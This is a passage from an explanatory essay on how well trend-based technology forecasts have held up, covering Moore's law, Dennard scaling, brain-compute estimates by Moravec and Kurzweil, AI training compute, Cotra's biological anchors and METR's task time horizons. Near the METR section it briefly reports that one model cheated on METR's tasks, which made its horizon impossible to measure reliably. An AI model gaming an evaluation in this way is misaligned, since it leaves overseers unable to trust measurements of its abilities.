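This has led many people to call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Competition gave companies a strong reason to keep pace. In the early 1980s, most American manufacturers tried to use new techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their older designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took it over. Mollick argues that before the Japanese companies arrived, such delays would simply have slowed the whole industry.

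But Moore's forecast cannot explain the early growth. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around his forecast in 1975, and the phrase "Moore's law" reached a wide public only around 1977, after the fastest growth was over. Nor did companies simply follow the roadmap. Semiconductor Digest reported that they reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year ahead of the 1999 edition's schedule.

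The roadmap also set targets for clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. The same companies adopted these targets and had similar reasons to meet them, but they missed them by a wide margin because processors had become too hot to run faster. Shared targets may have kept transistor counts growing steadily by helping companies coordinate their work, but they could not remove this physical limit.

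### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking a transistor without increasing the heat from each square millimetre of chip. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers reduce every length and the voltage to 0.7 times their old values. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Power per transistor therefore falls by about half. Its area also falls by half, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and give off no more heat than before. Moore had anticipated this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

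The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage. A lower operating voltage requires a lower threshold, but each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through the transistor when it is off. According to Rambus, a memory technology company, each new generation could no longer deliver its full gain in performance without using more power. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by 40% per generation, the heat per square millimetre doubles each time. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by about 40%.

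The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips would have melted if manufacturers had kept adding transistors without following Dennard scaling. That is true of the decades when clock speeds were rising. But between the Pentium 4 of 2004 and the H100 of 2022, the number of transistors on a chip rose 640-fold even though Dennard scaling had largely ended. Engineers managed this by holding clock speeds down, switching off idle parts of the chip and improving the cooling.

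### Forecasts of clock speed

The 2001 roadmap gave clock speeds up to 2016, in gigahertz, or billions of steps per second.

| Year | 2001 roadmap | Fast Intel desktop chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The forecast was nearly right for three years, but after fifteen years it was almost seven times too high. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reaches 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, still below the forecast for 2007.

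Kahng warned that clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation. About half of the past gain had come from dividing the work into smaller steps, and designers were running out of ways to divide it further. The roadmap therefore assumed that clock speed would double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that, instead of every two. Growth did slow, but by much more than the roadmap assumed.

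The reason was also in their tables, which projected that operating voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. The threshold voltage would fall from 0.19 volts to 0.003, at which a transistor would hardly switch off at all, and leakage would increase a thousandfold. In practice, fast desktop chips still needed around a volt or more in 2016.

The 1999 roadmap expected clock speeds to reach 4.15 gigahertz in 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. The 2001 edition raised the forecast to 5.2, making it less accurate, since Intel's fastest chip in 2005 ran at 3.8. The forecasters had become more optimistic just before the growth ended, after companies had beaten their targets for several years. By 2007 they expected clock speeds to increase by at most 25% per generation because of the limit on power.

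The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used some of the failed forecast in a chart of processor speeds in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart's source notes, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, list measurements for 1976 to 1999 and "data" for 2001 to 2016, but the later figures come from the industry roadmap's 2002 update, and most were still targets when the book appeared.

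Using transistor counts to judge how fast programs would run is the clearest proxy error among the historical cases. Buyers had come to expect that a chip with twice as many transistors would run their existing programs much faster. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson found that single-processor speed on standard tests grew by 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, but by only about 3.5% a year after 2015. Transistor counts kept rising throughout, so nobody could have detected the slowdown from them.

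### Growth across whole computer systems

Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only if a program can divide its work. If a fraction p of the work has to happen in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's work is sequential, a hundred cores make the program about nine times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

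Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, two computer scientists, stress that many users want to solve a larger problem in the same time, not the same problem sooner. A company with more cores can search more web pages or process more images. If each core gets its own share of the data, the amount of work rises by a factor of

p + (1 − p)n

With the same numbers, a hundred cores do about ninety times as much work as one. Training AI models divides well across cores, which is one reason it could keep growing after clock speeds levelled off.

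Denning and Lewis argue more broadly that computing grew exponentially at three levels, each supporting the others. Chips gained components, engineers removed bottlenecks such as slow memory from the systems around them, and more people bought the systems. The market had to grow because the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years. When one technology approached its limits, companies moved to another, as they did when they turned to multiple cores. Denning and Lewis are not satisfied with the explanation that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because carmakers would also like to sell a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon but cannot. They think computing is different because a chip consists of vast numbers of identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many steps.

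Their account explains why total computing kept growing when clock speeds did not. It is less convincing as a forecast that exponential growth will continue for decades, because a company can only move to a new technology if one is ready. They cite Jonathan Koomey's finding that the computing done per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. Koomey later found that after 2000 the doubling time was more than two and a half years.

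### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. For a typical mix of circuits, it promised about 15% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous generation, which entered production two to three years earlier. At that pace, density would take at least ten years to double.

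Cost has changed even more. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In 2023 Milind Shah of Google calculated that the cost per transistor had stopped falling about a decade earlier. Trade reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the generation before. If a wafer costs 50% more and holds 15% more transistors, each transistor costs about 30% more.

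Moore originally plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Manufacturers now build bigger chips mainly because customers will pay for the performance, above all in AI. The number of components per chip has stayed near its old curve, but the fall in cost per component that first made it worth plotting has largely ended. The roadmap has ended too. *Looking to the Future*, an account of its last edition, attributes this partly to the small gains each generation offered relative to its development cost.

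### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Some forecasters used the growth of computing to predict when machines would become as intelligent as people. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the calculation in detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job.

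He estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and so put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

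The estimate assumes that all brain tissue does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

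Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. He chose that price because he thought companies would not waste a $20 million supercomputer on work that any person could do. The doubling time had shrunk from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. By his account, AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, so computing power had to double 17.6 more times to match the brain. That would happen in 2016 at the fastest of these rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

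Exponential growth makes such a date insensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as estimated, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. But the date could still be wrong if something other than hardware is holding machines back.

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. He noted that programs for reading text, recognising speech and driving improved once faster machines arrived. He did not assume that intelligence would come as soon as the hardware did. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

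### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil made a similar calculation with a steeper curve. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines since the start of the twentieth century. He found a doubling time of three years before 1950, two years until 1966 and one year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and that a new technology would take over when Moore's law ended, which he expected by 2019 at the latest.

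The blog post *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), on A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, quotes the resulting forecast that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He put the singularity, a rupture in history caused by machine intelligence, in 2045.

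AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. That billionfold increase requires thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one about every five months. By the mid-2040s, the computing power produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why the singularity should occur at that multiple and not in the early 2030s, when annual production would already match all human brains. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected software to follow from brain research, which he thought was also advancing exponentially.

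The engineer Dan Luu, who also disputes Kurzweil's account of his own overall accuracy, argues that Kurzweil relied on the shape of the accelerating curve and missed what chip engineers already knew. Luu recalls that chip companies were racing to beat the roadmap around 2000, which briefly made growth look faster than exponential. Engineers widely expected this to be temporary and knew that Dennard scaling was about to end. Even undergraduate classes discussed it.

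### Hardware and capability in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has roughly come true, although growth did not follow his curve along the way. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes his later estimate that a personal computer of 2008 matched a brain weighing 0.1 grams. On his scale, that is about 6,700 MIPS, or 13 times the 1998 figure. Even doubling every 18 months would have produced a hundredfold increase.

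Graphics processors then made up much of the difference. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which went on sale for $999 in 2025, can do about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, just over half of Moravec's figure for the brain. With the low-precision numbers that AI models can use, it can do about 9 × 10¹⁴, nine times his figure. But these are simple operations done in parallel. A good 16-core desktop processor executes only around 3 × 10¹¹ general instructions per second, about 1/300 of Moravec's figure.

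Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much too high. In 2026, three years after his date, the same graphics processor is about 360 times slower than his estimate for the brain in ordinary arithmetic, or about 20 times slower when it uses its shortest number format. Computing per dollar on such processors has recently doubled every two to two and a half years. At that rate, closing the larger gap would take about two decades.

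Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 no longer looks far-fetched. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, though Kurzweil's bet calls for two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. By 2026, AI models could also write complex software and prove difficult theorems. Moravec had expected machines to master theorem proving early and both social interaction and hand-eye coordination last, but they became fluent in conversation well before robots could match people at most manual work.

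These successes do not show that the calculation behind the dates was right. Kurzweil expected machines to become intelligent once cheap hardware matched the brain and researchers had worked out how the brain functions. But capable models arrived while $1,000 still bought far less computing than he had forecast, and their developers did not create the software by copying the brain.

Moravec came closer to describing how it would happen. He suggested that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from huge sets of examples and that companies would then copy the results into individual machines. But he underestimated how much people would pay for the large computers. In 2024 xAI assembled 100,000 H100 chips, which together can do about 10²⁰ operations per second, a million times his estimate for a brain. Forecasters who had waited for a $1,000 machine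 to match the brain should have tracked how much companies would spend on large computers.

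## Training compute: forecasts of AI progress since 2018

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing $1,000 would buy. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) instead measured the largest computations by AI researchers, regardless of cost. OpenAI attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more computing power, and tracked computing power because the other two were hard to measure.

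The variable in this case was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A model contains many numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors.

### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes enough detail, anyone can count the operations. For language models, a good approximation is

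C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

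Researchers can estimate training compute by counting operations directly, or by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed they typically reach. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Two chips running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed would have done about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a direct count gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

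Estimates for recent models mostly start from the hardware, because developers now publish so little. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, a model of early 2026, on the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips. If each H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for three months, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

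OpenAI's graph ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Over those five years, the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

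Later estimates show training compute growing more slowly. One, based on many more models and data up to 2022, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

The difference between three months and six is enormous after eight and a half years.

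| Doubling time | Growth from May 2018 to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.2 billion-fold |
| 5.2 months | 900,000-fold |
| 6 months | 150,000-fold |
| 24 months | 20-fold |

The record for training compute has risen far less than a doubling every 3.4 or six months would imply. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 3,000 times as many. The estimate for Claude Mythos would raise that multiple to about 8,000.

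OpenAI's trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Most of that compute went into playing millions of games against itself, which many chips can do in parallel. GPT-3 came out 31 months later and used only about twice as much, while a 3.4-month doubling time would have required about 550 times as much. Growth measured from 2020 looks faster because it starts from more typical models.

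### Warnings that the trend would become unaffordable

OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it might last several more years. Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated how many in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the experiment's cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

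At that rate, an experiment would cost $20 billion within about four years, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. In five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, the share the United States had spent on building the atomic bomb. Even if specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last only about ten years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey called this a bold prediction.

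Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute* (2022). They found that if the 3.4-month trend continued, by about 2026 training the largest model would cost more than the American economy produces in a year. They concluded that growth in compute had to slow soon and that progress would depend more on better algorithms.

Their arithmetic is correct. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A run with a billion times AlphaGo Zero's compute would therefore cost more than $100 trillion, about what the world produces in a year.

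But the trend did not end because training became too expensive. GPT-3 was far below the 3.4-month curve in 2020, and it cost only a few million dollars. Training costs have since risen by about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues, the cost of a single run will reach Carey's $20 billion in about 2028 and his $200 billion in about 2030.

Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about five times what Carey thought the American government might spend on one experiment. A training run costs less than a thousandth of that $1 trillion. Companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so the largest run has become a poor guide to how much they spend on AI.

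### From compute to prediction error

A forecast of compute becomes a forecast of AI only if more compute makes models more capable. The best evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its error at predicting text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such laws for language models in January 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

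L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the average error per token, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The constant 1.69 is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.94, equivalent on average to choosing among e^1.94, or about 6.9, equally likely tokens. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the error to 1.81, equivalent to about 6.1 tokens.

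Predictions of a model's error from its training compute have been accurate over a wide range. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This is much better evidence than a curve drawn through past records, since researchers can test the relation between compute and error by training models of different sizes.

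### From prediction error to ability

The formula does not predict what a model with an error of 1.81 can do that one with an error of 1.94 can't. Some abilities improve smoothly, and OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on part of a programming test. But other abilities appear suddenly as models grow. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than a tenth of three-digit additions, and the full version solved 80%, although its error at predicting text was only slightly lower.

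Some forecasters avoided this problem by comparing training with the human brain. Carey asked when a training run would match eighteen years of a brain's computing, assuming that the AI learned as efficiently as a person. Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. By the lowest estimate, training AlphaGo Zero had already taken nine times as much compute as a brain uses in eighteen years, but it could only play Go. By the median estimate of 10¹⁸, eighteen years takes about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than were used to train Grok 4. Carey expected the trend in training compute to pass that level within three and a half years, by the beginning of 2022.

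### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a full forecast on comparisons of this kind in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it.

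She did not know which biological comparison was right, so she gave each one a weight.

| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computing that a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, each example lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, each example lasting hours or days | 30% |
| The same, each example lasting months or years | 15% |
| Network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
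| Computing done by all nervous systems during evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. For a brain-sized network, the calculation is

compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and several hundred trillion examples. The total is around 10³² operations if each example lasts half a minute, and about 3,000 times higher if each lasts a day. The evolution comparison gives about 10⁴¹. The weighted estimates centred on very roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ operations.

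What a developer can afford in a given year is

spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she expected this to double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit. For 2050, this gives roughly $500 billion in spending, 4 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar and a hundredfold gain from algorithms, which multiply to 2 × 10³⁴ effective operations. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

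### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The compute that transformative AI requires depends on its algorithm, which nobody knows in advance. He pointed out that Moravec had made a similar calculation decades earlier, and that AI forecasters tend to choose dates about thirty years away, as Cotra had. He suspected that transformative AI would come before 2050 but refused to give a date.

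In Cotra's defence, she used a range of estimates for the brain's computation rather than a single figure. The range covered so many orders of magnitude that her forecast date for transformative AI depended heavily on how quickly affordable compute would grow, which she could study without knowing the final algorithm.

That part of the forecast was close. Spending $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar would give a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. But Cotra badly underestimated the gain from better algorithms, in effect assuming a three- to sixfold gain in five years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated progress at about 3.5 times a year, or roughly 500 times in five years. Retrospectives in 2025 and 2026, including one by Scott Alexander, identified this underestimate as the main reason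 her date was too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Yudkowsky was therefore right about which assumption was weakest. But developers reached today's abilities by improving neural networks and training them with far more compute, as Cotra had expected, and did not need a completely different kind of program.

### Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer answers

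There was some evidence of rapid algorithmic progress before Cotra wrote. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet took a 44th as much compute in 2019 as in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers find it easier to improve at a well-defined test than at the full range of human work.

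Until 2024, developers used most of their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their working at length before they answer.

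Generating those chains also uses compute. A model can now do better on a hard problem by working on it longer, with no further training. Training compute excludes this extra work, so it no longer accounts for all the computing behind a result.

For a while, companies put less emphasis on larger pre-training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, attributes this to the quicker gains available from reasoning. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better at most tasks than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but it probably used less training compute, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

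Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Compute kept growing at about its old rate, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 many forecasters have extrapolated a measure of what models can do. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of computer tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Longer tasks are usually harder, so each model's success rate falls as the human time rises. They fitted a curve to the results for each model. If t is the time a task takes a person, the chance that the model succeeds is

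p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The constant b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds at two-thirds of tasks of length h/2 and one-third of tasks of length 2h, and its time horizon at an 80% success rate is h/4.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading the horizon as a guarantee of success. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

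In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR repeated the analysis with more long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon's doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days, close to the seven months METR had first reported. For models released since 2023, it was only 131 days, just over four months.

The models then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached that level in spring 2026. METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours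 if it counted them as success.

METR therefore added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

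The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. A consistent error as large as the differences in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the longer tasks.

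### How a compute slowdown would affect the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues connected the new variable to the old one. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If all compute for research and development grows at the rate g, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to g, and the horizon grows at

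γ(1 + k)g

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute, and k how strongly algorithmic progress does. Both are constant, so if compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon halves too.

They then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

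To check the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. The team described this evidence as limited.

Events since then fit the model less well. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate, about 3.3 times a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, so on this model compute should now be growing about tenfold a year too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Each gigawatt now supports more computing, but tripling every year is still well short of what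 the model requires. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the horizon grow faster, but this effect may fade once companies have expanded reinforcement learning as far as they can afford.

The model also assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, doesn't speed it up. If AI can speed up research without more chips, the slowdown will matter less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study, published with heavy redactions in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

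Limits on training time and chip supply also give reason to expect slower growth in compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. On current trends, developers will reach that limit in about 2027. The leading companies have also increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

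### Forecasts compared with the models of late 2026

Most forecasts of the time horizon have been too low, though not all.

| Forecast | For | Forecast horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress in 2025 | August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from March 2025 | November 2026 | 6 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |

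The forecast of eight hours comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought such fast progress reasonably plausible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. When the speedup didn't happen, he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

Cotra, who now works at METR, started from a horizon of about five hours and raised her forecast slightly above the long-run trend. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 5 to 66 hours, and METR has since changed its tasks, so the size of her error is unclear.

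Forecasts of more general AI have moved in the same direction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026, the median was 2032. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s too. None of these dates has arrived, so the shift shows only that forecasters think their earlier dates were too late.

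METR's original tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check the answers, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that AI can do any week-long job. In November METR added tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on such tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because METR times people new to a project, who need longer than employees who know it well, and because real work includes requests that nobody could complete.

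The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If real work always lagged the tests by a factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current rate, and the trend would still be a useful guide. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend in test results implied. If that continues, the forecasts will contain a proxy error, because test horizons will rise as predicted while AI's usefulness at work falls further behind. So far, his evidence covers four months at one company.

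## Solar power: growth that official projections left out

Most of the failed forecasts so far extended a surge for too long. For years, the official projections of solar power were instead based on the assumption that a surge was about to end, which might seem safer.

The official projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo. Each year its *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar capacity the world will add. Capacity is the power that panels can produce in full sunshine, measured here in gigawatts (GW).

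### Projected and actual additions

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the agency's projections with actual installations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he found that the agency had assumed in every outlook since 2002 that solar would hardly grow or would even contract. On his chart, the curve of actual installations rises steeply, and each projection branches off almost horizontally from a higher point than the one before.

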